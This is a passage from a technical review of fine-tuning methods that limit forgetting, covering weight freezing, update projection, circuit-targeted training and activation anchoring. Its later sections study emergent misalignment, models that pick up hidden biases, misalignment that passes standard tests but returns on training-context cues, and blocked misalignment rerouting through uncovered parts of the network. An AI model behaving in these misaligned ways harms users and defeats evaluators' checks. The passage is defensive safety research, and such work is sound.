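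These results come from one small network and mostly from one pair of tasks. On a second pair, which used different classes of photographs, the removal-value core scored 27 to 30 points higher than a random core on a measure that combines old and new accuracy. However, it had no clear advantage over DEFT when the two were compared at equal accuracy on the new task.

### Choosing which weights to freeze in a language model

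Cutting connections is much harder in a transformer, because frozen neurons read from the same residual stream that every trainable component writes to. Aguilar therefore kept the connections and tried to limit changes to the stream by freezing all the attention weights, the largest source of changed inputs, and then the MLP weights whose updates would most disturb later computation.

To find those MLP weights, consider a matrix that computes y = Wx. If training changes the weight W(i,j) by δ, output i changes by δ × x(j). This change depends on the size of the input but not on the size of the weight. Its effect on the rest of the network also depends on how strongly later steps amplify output i. If updates to different weights have similar sizes and unrelated signs, their expected squared effects simply add up, and each weight gets its own score, called its drift-value:

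π(i,j) = r(i)² × average of x(j)²

Here r(i)² is the amplification of output i, which Aguilar estimates from the next weight matrix and the activation function before it. A weight whose input has an average square of 4 and whose output has an amplification of 9 scores 4 × 9 = 36 even if the weight is close to zero, so freezing it prevents a large disturbance.

The Fisher score for the same weight also uses the input x(j), but multiplies it by the gradient of the loss with respect to output i, so it requires a backward pass for every calibration prompt. Drift-value requires only one forward pass and no loss.

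Aguilar tested these scores by teaching Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts, each phrased in four ways, in 40 passes through the data. The learning rate was high enough to cause severe forgetting. The retention score was the model's lowest accuracy across three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25. The acquisition score was the share of facts for which the model ranked the right answer above nine wrong ones.

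Each selection method froze 35.2% of the weights in every MLP matrix, matching the share of the model's MLP weights that ordinary training in bf16 freezes by accident. This 16-bit number format, often used in training, stores weights above about 0.03 so coarsely that a typical update of 0.0001 is lost in rounding, and 35.2% of this model's MLP weights are that large. Aguilar used a form of rounding that keeps small updates on average, so that the comparison would depend only on the weights frozen deliberately.

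| Frozen weights | Retention | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.577 | – |
| None (full fine-tuning) | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and random MLP weights | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and MLP weights with the highest drift-value | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Attention and MLP weights with the highest Fisher score | 0.511 | 0.989 |

Full fine-tuning left the model close to chance on its worst test. Freezing with drift-value recovered about 24 of the 31 points lost, and the model learned the new facts just as well. About 9 of those 24 points came from freezing attention, 7 from freezing any third of the MLP weights, and 8 from choosing the MLP weights well. The choice of MLP weights mattered in all nine repetitions, but two-thirds of the benefit came from training fewer weights.

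Drift-value and Fisher scores were too close to separate, both here and in five other models. Drift-value was clearly ahead only in Qwen2.5-1.5B after 160 passes through the data, by 0.043. Fisher scores also went out of date faster. When Aguilar recomputed the scores after 40 passes, the overlap between the new and original sets of weights (shared weights divided by all weights in either set) was 0.47 to 0.55 for Fisher and 0.75 to 0.76 for drift-value. Updating the Fisher set every 20 passes removed its disadvantage.

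The choice of which weights to freeze matters most where freezing attention still leaves a lot of forgetting. Across 15 combinations of model, learning rate and number format, drift-value recovered 20% to 46% of the remaining loss, beyond what random freezing did. In the smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, drift-value made no clear difference.

Selecting whole neurons was less successful. In Qwen3-1.7B with 40% of the neurons frozen, the removal-value and DEFT cores did no better than random ones, as one would expect if the frozen neurons' inputs kept changing. Freezing the top-scoring half of the attention heads in each layer was also no better than freezing a random half. About a third of the MLP weights hold 89% to 96% of the total drift-value, but importance is spread more evenly across heads. This could make it harder to protect circuits, which researchers usually describe as lists of heads.

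Aguilar computed drift-value from 12 short prompts unrelated to the tests, and replacing ordinary calibration text with random tokens gave almost the same retention. The score must therefore reflect general properties of the network, such as which inputs tend to be large, more than how the model answers any particular kind of question, so it doesn't locate a circuit in the usual sense. The results show that freezing a well-chosen third of the MLP weights protects general ability, but not that freezing a circuit for one behaviour would protect that behaviour.

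In a vision transformer, Aguilar tried the more conservative approach of freezing the whole original network and adding 10% more neurons to each MLP layer. The model had to learn to recognise objects from three-dimensional point clouds without losing its accuracy on photographs, which started at 0.728. Accuracy on photographs fell to 0.725 with the added neurons, and to 0.440 when attention and the MLP weights with the highest drift-value were frozen instead. Accuracy on the point clouds was almost the same for the two methods (0.868 and 0.882, respectively). The frozen network kept working even though the new neurons also wrote to its residual stream, but the model became larger.

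### Blocking directions instead of weights

Freezing a weight blocks every change to it, including harmless ones. Another approach lets all the weights in a layer change but blocks the changes that would affect old inputs. Lundstrom-Imanov (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, calls one version of this low-rank circuit projection. It collects a layer's activations on the old task, finds the k directions that account for most of them, and removes those directions from every update:

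W ← W − η × G × P, with P = I − UUᵀ

G is the gradient, η is the step size, and the columns of U are the k directions. Suppose the old input is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.3, 0.95). An ordinary update for the new input would also change the output for the old one, because their dot product is 0.3. The projection replaces the new input in the update with (0, 0.95), whose dot product with the old input is zero, so the layer's output for the old input stays the same. As with frozen weights, the protection fails if earlier layers start sending the layer different inputs.

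k sets the balance between retaining old skills and learning new ones. In the open model Llama 4 Scout, the paper reports that blocking 5% of the directions gave 48.4% accuracy on an old coding task and 76.4% on new mathematics problems. Blocking 20% gave 74.8% and 75.1%, and blocking 40% gave 78.1% and 61.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 35.1% and 76.8%, and elastic weight consolidation gave 56.1% and 71.2%.

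These figures are questionable. The paper reports forgetting in ten closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, after the same three-stage fine-tuning, but doesn't explain how an outside researcher could have trained them. It also gives Llama 4 Scout's coding accuracy as 35.1% both after one new task and after two. Despite its name, the method selects whole blocks whose activations have drifted rather than looking for a circuit. The comparison also lacks a random control, such as blocking an equal number of random directions in the same layers.

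### Training only the new task's circuit

Researchers have used targeted updating to remove knowledge from models, to correct facts, and to teach new skills. Chen and colleagues, who tracked circuits during the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, tested whether locating the circuit actually helps. For each of five tasks, they used three methods:

1. Train every weight.
2. Find the 800 components (attention or MLP matrices) that matter most for the task in the base model, and train only those.
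3. Train 800 random components, with the same proportion of attention and MLP matrices.

The 800 components were about a fifth of the total. On arithmetic, training only the located components gave better accuracy than training everything, but no better than training random components. Chen and colleagues suggest that both restricted methods helped because fewer parameters are easier to optimise.

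They attribute the failure of localisation to circuits migrating during ordinary fine-tuning. A circuit found in the base model contains only some of the components that the trained model will use. Freezing the other components blocks changes that the task needs, much as freezing randomly chosen components would. As evidence, they found that training only the located components moved the circuits further than training all components did.

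They also varied the number of trained components from 500 to 4,000 and report that localisation beat random selection once 3,000 to 3,500 components were trained. That is nearly 80% of the model, which leaves little to protect. The advantage also looks small, since arithmetic accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 with either method at every size. Accuracy on the science questions, which the model was supposed to retain, stayed between 0.24 and 0.27. This is about chance for four-option questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about which method better preserves old abilities.

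Other researchers had reported large benefits from localisation, mostly when removing or editing facts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the greater stability of MLP layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. To test this, they trained models to lose either hazardous biology knowledge or the ability to continue a repeated pattern. For biology, updating the located components scored 0.736 on removal and 0.457 on the retained science questions, against 0.716 and 0.441 for random components. For repeated patterns, the scores were 0.955 and 0.367, against 0.952 and 0.359. Localisation helped more for biology, as they had predicted, but only by about 0.02 on each measure.

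In the most direct test of their explanation, they fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the circuit in the result, then went back to the base model and trained only those components. This gave a substantial advantage on both the new task and the retained one. It supports the idea that localisation failed because it relied on an out-of-date circuit, though they tested only one task. The method is useless in practice because finding the circuit requires doing the full fine-tuning first.

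The result is less discouraging for protective freezing than for targeted updating. Training only the new task's circuit requires knowing which components the model will use later, but the components that support an old behaviour can be found by studying the base model. Aguilar's scores, which also came from the base model, beat random selection.

### Predicting the later circuit

Three of the same researchers have tried to make that prediction. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, first train the model very briefly, on 1% of the data for one pass at 1% of the normal learning rate. The resulting small change in the weights, Δθ, shows the direction in which training starts to move. They then assume that training continues K times as far in the same direction, and estimate how much each component will matter at the end:

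E(later) ≈ E(now) + ½ × [S(now) + S(later)] × K × Δθ

E is a component's effect on the output, as estimated by attribution patching, and S is the rate at which that effect changes as the weights change. Suppose a head has an effect of 2 that grows by 0.5 per step at the start and 0.3 per step at the end. Over ten steps, the average growth is 0.4 per step, so the predicted effect is 6. A head that looks unimportant in the base model can therefore end up among the components to train. Because the right value of K is unknown in advance, the method averages the estimates over ten values.

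They report that this guides fine-tuning of Mistral-7B better than existing localisation methods, with further tests on models of 13 and 30 billion parameters. They also compared it with a simpler method that locates the circuit directly in the briefly trained model, and found that the advantage of extrapolating grew as the new task got harder. If the existing methods do no better than random selection, as in the arithmetic experiment, a method that clearly beats them should also beat random selection, but only if the tasks and the number of trained components are comparable.

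The weak point is the assumption that the direction stays constant. In the study that tracked Pythia's circuits with LoRA, circuits changed fastest at the start of training and then settled. A brief training run covers only the start of this process, so it would miss any later change in direction.

### A circuit that transfers between languages

Targeted updating may work better when the new task is close to one the model can already do. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) located a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for judging the sentiment of Indonesian text. They then trained it to do the same in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau, four related languages with little training data, using between 25 and 100 examples per language.

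Corrupted prompts are hard to write for natural text, so Nur'aini and colleagues compared each head's output with its average over examples that had equal numbers of each label. They scored the head by how much the difference pushes the model towards the right label and away from the others. A head with a large output that favours the wrong label therefore gets a low score.

The circuit had about 63 of the model's 512 heads. Training updated only these heads and the normalization layers, about 2.4% of the parameters. Comparison runs updated the same number of random heads outside the circuit, heads with scores near zero, or heads that worked against the right answer.

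Ablating the located heads cut accuracy on Indonesian by 53%, while ablating the same number of random heads outside the circuit cut it by 14%. But training heads outside the circuit sometimes improved accuracy in the new languages as much as training the located heads did. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that the model can learn either by adjusting the existing mechanism or by using heads that previously had little to do with the task. Chen and colleagues similarly found that random components can learn a new task as well as located ones.

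The advantage of training the circuit was that it most consistently preserved performance in Indonesian and on related tasks. The advantage in the original language also appeared on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

This result is surprising, because training the heads behind an old ability should put that ability at the greatest risk. It probably occurs because the new and old tasks require almost the same computation. An update that improves sentiment judgements in Javanese changes the heads in a way that also suits Indonesian, so here the overlap between inputs helps. The result may not apply to a refusal circuit while the model learns contract law, since the two tasks have little in common.

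### Training the least or the most important parts

Another option is to choose which weights to train without using the new task. Wang, Ping and colleagues, in *LoKI*, train the parts of the MLP layers that contribute least to general ability, on the theory that these have spare capacity. They work with the rows of each MLP's output matrix, each of which computes one entry of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. For each MMLU question, they estimate how much each row contributes to the answer by scaling the row's output up from zero and averaging the gradients along the way. They then freeze everything except the rows that most often rank lowest and train those on the new task.

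The method trains the same number of rows in every layer, because rows with very high and very low contributions tend to occur in the same layers. Training the lowest-scoring rows in the whole network would concentrate the changes in a few layers, and such an imbalance made forgetting worse in the experiments. The method reportedly retained general abilities better than other methods that train few parameters, with comparable or better results on the new task.

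They compare their selection rule with choosing the rows that have the highest or lowest scores across the whole network. This tests whether balancing the layers helps, but testing whether the scores help would require training random rows, with the same number in each layer. Scores from MMLU also can't identify parts that matter only for behaviour the exam doesn't test. For example, the method could select for training a row that contributes nothing to answering exam questions but matters for refusing a harmful request.

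The opposite approach is to fine-tune only the keystone neurons, whose removal makes a model fail at everything. Ji and colleagues report that this improved mathematical reasoning and performance on a safety task more than full fine-tuning did, and that it preserved other abilities better.

This is surprising because small changes to keystone neurons can greatly reduce a model's performance. When Ji and colleagues multiplied the outputs of all the keystone neurons in two Qwen2.5 models by the same factor, performance fell steeply whether the factor was above or below one. Scaling the same number of randomly chosen neurons did much less harm. However, fine-tuning adjusts each weight separately to reduce the loss, so it may make useful changes that uniform scaling can't.

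Their main comparison is between training only the keystone neurons and training the whole model, so it can't show that the choice of neurons reduced forgetting. Training very few parameters limits forgetting no matter which ones they are, and both Aguilar's results and the experiment with 800 components suggest that this accounts for much of the benefit. To isolate the effect of choosing the keystone neurons, they would also need to train an equal number of random neurons and compare the two models at the same score on the new task.

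## Holding activations close to the original model

Freezing a circuit's weights leaves its inputs free to change. Activation anchoring works the other way round. Every weight can change, but the training loss rises when chosen activations move away from those of the base model on the same text. The general form is

loss = L(new) + λ × (distance between the current activations and the base model's)

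where L(new) and λ mean the same as in elastic weight consolidation. To measure the distance, the training procedure runs a frozen copy of the base model on every batch. With LoRA the copy needs almost no extra memory, because switching off the correction BA restores the base model.

An anchor constrains activations but not the weights that produce them, so fine-tuning can still change the weights in ways that cancel out. Freezing the circuit would prevent those changes.

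### Outputs, whole layers and chosen features

Anchoring methods differ mainly in which activations they compare. The KL penalty compares only the model's final probabilities:

loss = L(new) + λ × Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / p₀(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, p(v) is the probability the model in training gives to v as the next token, and p₀(v) is the base model's probability. If the base model splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens and the fine-tuned model splits it 0.6 to 0.4, the sum is about 0.31. This penalty discourages any change in the model's output probabilities but doesn't restrict how the network computes them.

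A stricter version compares whole layers:

loss = L(new) + λ × ‖x − x₀‖²

LDIFS, which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalizes the squared distance between x and x₀ during fine-tuning. Here x joins the residual stream vectors at chosen layers and all token positions into one long vector, and x₀ is the same vector in the base model. The penalty treats all directions alike, so a change of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the squared distance whether it lies along a direction that later components use for refusal or along one that they don't use.

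The most selective version compares only a chosen set K of features, such as SAE latents:

loss = L(new) + λ × Σ (z(k) − z₀(k))², summed over the features k in K

z(k) is the activation of latent k and z₀(k) is its activation in the base model. All other features can move freely, so this version interferes least with the new task. It also depends most on having picked the right features.

### Emergent misalignment as the test case

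Much of the work on anchoring in language models concerns emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with other datasets, with reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training. They used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features, of which a toxic persona feature controlled the behaviour most strongly.

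This is a convenient test for anchoring because a good method must let the model learn the narrow task while stopping the behaviour from spreading, and both can be measured.

The measurements are rough, however. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the usual single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied, and that superficial properties of the training data strongly affect how permanent it looks. Large differences between methods tested in the same study are therefore more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

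### Preventative steering

Preventative steering also acts on activations during training, but it has no reference model and no penalty. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a use for persona vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to traits such as malice. To find one, researchers have the model answer the same questions under a system prompt that asks for the trait and under one that asks for helpfulness, and subtract the average activations:

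e = average h (trait prompt) − average h (helpful prompt)

During fine-tuning they add this vector to one layer, replacing h with h + α × e, and stop when training ends.

Adding an unwanted trait during training can keep the model from learning it. Suppose the training data would push the model 4 units along e, the trait's direction. If the developer adds 5 units during training, the weights don't have to move in that direction, and may even move 1 unit the other way to compensate. In that case, removing the 5 units after training leaves the model at −1 instead of 4. An anchor would instead let the data push the model along e but penalize the movement.

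Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on sycophancy and hallucination in three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on data that displays the trait, which raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Steering at the highest strength tested reduced sycophancy to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only to 76% in the largest model, and hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all three.

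Steering also changed untargeted behaviour. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the hallucination vector cut the share of successful attacks from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much larger change than in hallucination itself. The sycophancy vector had small effects that differed in direction between models and safety tests. General knowledge scores barely moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these changes. Each figure comes from a single run. The hallucination data had already weakened refusal before any steering, so Tang and colleagues suggest the vector may mostly have counteracted that damage.

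### Comparing the defences

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared these methods directly in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets, each with 5,400 ordinary-looking examples that had subtly harmful answers. One dataset contained code with hidden vulnerabilities, and the other three contained bad legal, medical and security advice. They then asked the fine-tuned models general questions and had another model score the answers.

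Kaczér and colleagues also tested two defences that change the training data. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to the system prompt during training, so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction. Interleaving mixes safe examples into the training data. In its most effective version, they picked examples to which the aligned model assigned high probability and deliberately misaligned models assigned low probability, then removed refusals, because too many refusals made the model's answers incoherent.

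The table shows percentages for the 7B model, averaged over the four datasets. "Narrow" is the harmful behaviour that the training data teach. Kaczér and colleagues treat losing this behaviour as a drawback, because a defence that blocks it interferes with the training task. The last column shows accuracy on the hardest tier of a harmless algebra task in which the arithmetic symbols swap meanings.

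| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent answers | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 37.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Whole-layer distance | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 37.7 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 39.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 38.4 |
| Selected safe examples (5%) | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 38.5 |

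The KL penalty prevented most of the spread, but it also halved the narrow behaviour and stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols at all. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the fine-tuning data, so when the task calls for an answer to which the base model gives a very low probability, the penalty pulls the model back towards its old answer. It is unclear how often this matters in practice. On questions in Faroese, a language the base model could not handle, the penalty raised the score from 41.6% to 44.6%.

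Penalising distance across whole layers left broad misalignment, narrow misalignment and incoherence unchanged from the undefended model, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to constrain training. Kaczér and colleagues tried strengths from 0.01 to 1 and saw almost no difference between them. The result is therefore weak evidence against anchoring whole layers in general.

Preventative steering produced the lowest broad misalignment, but in the 32B model it also cut bad legal advice from 31% to under 1%, blocking the task it was supposed to leave alone. It failed badly in reinforcement learning. Training on school mathematics raised a 3B model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but training with an evil persona vector added at strength 5 lowered it to 38%. A mild KL penalty reduced the final accuracy by only three points. Kaczér and colleagues and Tang and colleagues may have reached opposite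 results on preventative steering because the former mainly measured a side effect of the data, while the latter measured the trait that the data taught directly.

Adding selected safe examples gave the best overall balance, although it doesn't anchor any activations. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three defences, including mixing in benign data and training on benign data afterwards, and found that all three worked on standard questions but that misalignment returned when the questions contained cues from the training context. A model can therefore pass the kind of test that Kaczér and colleagues used and still misbehave in deployment if users' prompts resemble the fine-tuning data.

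Staying close to a reference model can also backfire. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how a model picks up a hidden bias from training data that don't openly express it. In one set-up, strengthening the training method's KL penalty towards the reference model made the model acquire more of the bias. Penalties on the size of LoRA corrections had a similar effect in high-rank models. One possible reason is that a broad shift in character can take a smaller change than a narrow one. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that models need smaller weight updates to become generally misaligned than to become misaligned in only one domain. A penalty that favours small changes could therefore favour the broad shift, which is a reason to penalise particular features instead.

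### BLOCK-EM: choosing the features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise only features that they had shown to control emergent misalignment. Their main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an existing sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of its 32 layers, with about 131,000 latents. Adapting the method of Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, they narrowed these down to 20:

1. Fine-tune the model normally on bad financial advice until it becomes misaligned. Run it and the base model on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misbehaviour, and record how much each latent's average activation differs between them. Keep the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
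2. Steer each candidate by adding its direction to the residual stream at every token. Push the base model the way the latent moved in fine-tuning, and see whether misalignment appears. Then push the misaligned model the opposite way, and see whether misalignment recedes. Keep about 40 from each list.
3. Repeat the steering at a range of strengths, using the strongest one at which no more than 10% of answers become incoherent. Rank the latents by their effect at that strength and keep the top 20.

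Steering distinguishes latents that cause a behaviour from those that only change alongside it, which score near zero. If pushing a latent raises misalignment in the base model from 0% to 30%, and pushing it the other way lowers misalignment in the misaligned model from 40% to 15%, the latent scores 30 + 25 = 55 points. The final calibration is needed because some directions damage the model's writing at strengths where others do not.

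### The one-sided penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then go back to the base model and fine-tune it again with the penalty switched on. They divide the 20 latents into K⁺, those that rose when the model became misaligned, and K⁻, those that fell:

penalty = average over answer tokens of [ Σ max(0, z(k) − z₀(k))² over K⁺ + Σ max(0, z₀(k) − z(k))² over K⁻ ]

Suppose a latent in K⁺ has an activation of 0.2 in the base model on some token. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.5, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. If fine-tuning lowers it to 0.1, the penalty is zero, because a drop moves the model away from misalignment. For a latent in K⁻, the penalties for the same two changes would be zero and 0.01. The two-sided formula given earlier would penalise both changes for either latent.

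The reference value z₀(k) comes from the frozen base model on the same token of the same text. A latent can therefore be strongly active wherever the base model would also activate it, and the penalty applies only to the excess. The multiplier λ is large, so even a small excess matters. At λ = 1,000, a single latent that stayed 0.03 above its reference on every answer token would add 0.9 to the loss.

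### Results after one pass through the data

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice and tested it on 29 prompts that they had not used to select latents. Two other models judged the answers.

| Penalty strength λ | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |

The base model gave no misaligned answers. With a penalty weight of 1,000, the fine-tuned model still learned to give bad financial advice about as well as it did without the penalty, and its answers remained coherent. At a weight of 100,000, 12% of its answers were incoherent, so part of the safety gain came with a loss of usable output.

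Much of that side effect disappeared when they froze layers 21 to 32. The penalty acts on layer 20 and can only influence the weights up to that layer, so the later layers are otherwise free to adapt to the constrained activations. With those layers frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, incoherence stayed close to its starting level, and the model learned the task just as well. Freezing can therefore complement anchoring, since the anchor limits changes to the activations and freezing prevents changes to the layers that use them.

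The 20 latents also worked outside finance, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused them while fine-tuning on six other kinds of bad advice or insecure code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. They repeated the procedure on a smaller Llama model and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with similar results. A larger set of 42 latents appears to do better, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it, with misalignment reductions between 95% and 98% and a gain in narrow-task performance of either 25% or 40%.

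Across the six domains, the BLOCK-EM paper compared its method with the KL penalty, preventative steering, inoculation prompting, and steering applied after training. BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment than any of them at a similar level of task performance. The paper did not test whole-layer distance or the interleaving method that worked best for Kaczér and colleagues, so we don't yet know whether BLOCK-EM or interleaving works better. The studies also define a misaligned answer differently, so their percentages can't be compared.

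All of these results come from a single pass through the training data. Misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, so it is unclear what the penalty had preserved.

### Which part of the method does the work

To check whether the choice of features mattered, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 random latents instead, and misalignment did not fall. This control is weaker than it seems, because only a few latents in a sparse autoencoder are active on any token, so a penalty on 20 random ones out of 131,000 would rarely apply.

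A harder comparison penalised the 20 latents whose activations had changed most during misaligned fine-tuning, selected without the steering tests. These latents were certainly active, but penalising them reduced misalignment only partly. The gap between this result and the full method's is better evidence that steering identifies latents that matter for misalignment.

Shuffling which of the same 20 latents counted as rising and which as falling made the penalty much less effective. Penalising only the rising latents or only the falling ones also weakened it. When latents were added to the penalty one by one, misalignment dropped sharply at around 13. The three latents added just before that point did little on their own, so the effect seems to depend on covering enough of the set.

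The same procedure was much less effective at the last layer, although the autoencoder used there had been built for a slightly different version of the model.

### Anchoring a circuit worth keeping

BLOCK-EM stops an unwanted feature from growing, which is easier than preserving a wanted circuit. The fine-tuning data push the unwanted feature up, so a penalty computed on those data will detect the change. A wanted circuit may be inactive on the same data. For example, training data about contract law rarely call for a refusal, so a refusal latent would be zero in both the original and fine-tuned models on almost every token. The penalty would then stay near zero even as the circuit that produces the latent decayed. To protect the circuit, a developer would have to add prompts that activate it and compute the penalty on those too.

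A wanted feature also needs a two-sided penalty, because it can cause problems by becoming too weak or too strong. If a refusal feature becomes too weak, the model helps with harmful requests, and if it becomes too strong, the model refuses harmless ones. The closest BLOCK-EM comes to this is a one-sided penalty that keeps its K⁻ latents from falling below their level in the base model. Holding a latent steady at layer 20 also doesn't preserve the heads that produced it.

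There seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that locates a circuit in a language model and anchors its activations during fine-tuning to preserve it. In the closest work, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to classify photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved only 19% of the features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the original model. Penalising the squared distance between the final-layer activations of the fine-tuned and original models restored the overall geometry almost completely, but preserved only 67% of the features. The penalty also recovered most of the model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. Anchoring a whole layer can therefore work, and its failure in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments may come from the setting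 or the strength of the penalty.

To control which features survive, Morelli and colleagues penalise any feature that is active after fine-tuning but was inactive on the same image in the original model. Their autoencoder always activates a fixed number of features, so blocking new ones forces the model to keep the old ones and change only their strengths. Given a fire truck that the original model mistakes for a pickup, it can strengthen "ladder" and weaken "red paint". They add a second term that penalises any change the autoencoder's features can't express:

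‖Δr − W Δs‖²

where Δr is the change in the model's representation, Δs the change in the features, and W the matrix that turns features back into a representation. Without it, the model could change in ways the autoencoder doesn't register. They report that the method matched or beat the best existing ones on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and on its harder variants. It keeps a vocabulary of features in one layer, however, and the layers below could compute those features in a new way.

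*PRISM* (2026) anchors a language model less specifically, by penalising changes in the overall shape of its representations. In fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the penalty reduced the average forgetting score on five other benchmarks from 0.815 to 0.680, and the model learned the new task slightly better. A penalty on changes to the weights reduced the score only to 0.763. Freezing layers led to less forgetting, but only because the model learned less.

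Rojas Nunez and colleagues' experiment has most of what a direct test would need, but it compared only ordinary training methods. Two more runs would show whether anchoring a located circuit preserves more than anchoring any equally large part of the network. One would penalise changes in the outputs of the base circuit's heads on prompts from the old tasks, and the other would do the same for an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

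## Whether fixed activations mean the same computation

Activation anchoring leaves the later weights that read an activation free to change, so the computation can change even when the activation matches the base model's perfectly. An activation can also change a lot while the model keeps computing the same thing, so a large difference does not mean that the computation has changed.

### Two counterexamples

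Suppose a unit late in the network computes

output = 2a + w × b

Here a is the activation that a developer has anchored, and b is an activation that the unit ignores in the base model because w is 0. If a and b are both 1, the output is 2. If fine-tuning changes w to −3, the output becomes 2 − 3 = −1. Neither activation has changed, so a penalty on changes to a, b or both would stay at zero. To prevent the change in output, the developer would have to freeze w or anchor the output too.

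Suppose the activation is the vector (1, 0) and the unit reads it with the weights (2, 0), so its output is 2. Fine-tuning rotates the activation to (0, 1) and the weights to (0, 2). The output is still 2, but a squared-distance penalty on the activation would be 1² + 1² = 2.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove that both situations are common in two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden vectors W₁x but leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. To show how much freedom this gives, they set the weights so that the hidden vectors for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant while the network still solves its task perfectly.

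Solutions have much less freedom when the total squared size of the weights is as small as the task allows. The training data then determine how similar any two hidden vectors are, so the hidden vectors can only be rotated or reflected together. Braun and colleagues also show that a network must use such task-specific representations for its outputs to withstand random noise in the weights, but not if they only have to withstand noise in the inputs. Their proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations of nonlinear ones followed the same pattern. A real fine-tuned model may therefore have less room to change its activations than the elephant example suggests.

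Activations that match on the training inputs can also differ on other inputs, as with the circuit that came to compute 6s² instead of 6s. The difference can be very large when a variable that feeds the activation is near zero throughout the training text. Suppose the anchored activation is h = x₁ + g × x₂, and x₂ is 0.01 in the training text. If fine-tuning raises g from 0 to 5, h moves by 0.05 and the squared penalty is 0.0025. On a later input where x₂ is 1, h is off by 5, and the penalty would be 10,000 times as large.

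### When a blocked behaviour came back

In BLOCK-EM, behaviour changed even though the penalised activations barely moved. When training went beyond one pass, misalignment gradually returned despite strong penalties on the 20 latents at layer 20. Ustaomeroglu and Qu closely examined one such model, trained for two passes at λ = 3,000. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, but the model gave misaligned answers to about 32% of the test prompts, compared with 40% for the unpenalised model after one pass. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the longer runs used a different learning-rate schedule.

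Rerouting is when a constrained behaviour returns through parts of the network that the constraint doesn't cover. If misalignment depends on the sum of two features, training can still raise one while the other is held at zero. Training also favoured this here, because every example of bad financial advice rewards a computation close to the blocked one.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which can hold together:

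- **Dictionary drift.** The sparse autoencoder stays fixed while the model changes. If the directions it uses come to mean something else, holding a latent steady no longer restrains the original mechanism.
- **Incomplete coverage.** The first 20 layers may carry the misaligned signal through other latents, or through parts of the activation that the autoencoder misses.
- **Downstream bypass.** Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't reach, may learn to produce misaligned answers from the constrained activations.

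To test downstream bypass, they froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training. Misalignment still returned, so its return doesn't require the later layers to adapt, though those layers may contribute when they are free to change.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also patched activations from the base model into the misaligned one. In one experiment, they replaced the prompt tokens' activations at a single layer, then let the model write its answer without further changes. Replacing them at an early layer reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or later. The researchers call this weak but consistent evidence that the early layers set up the misaligned signal.

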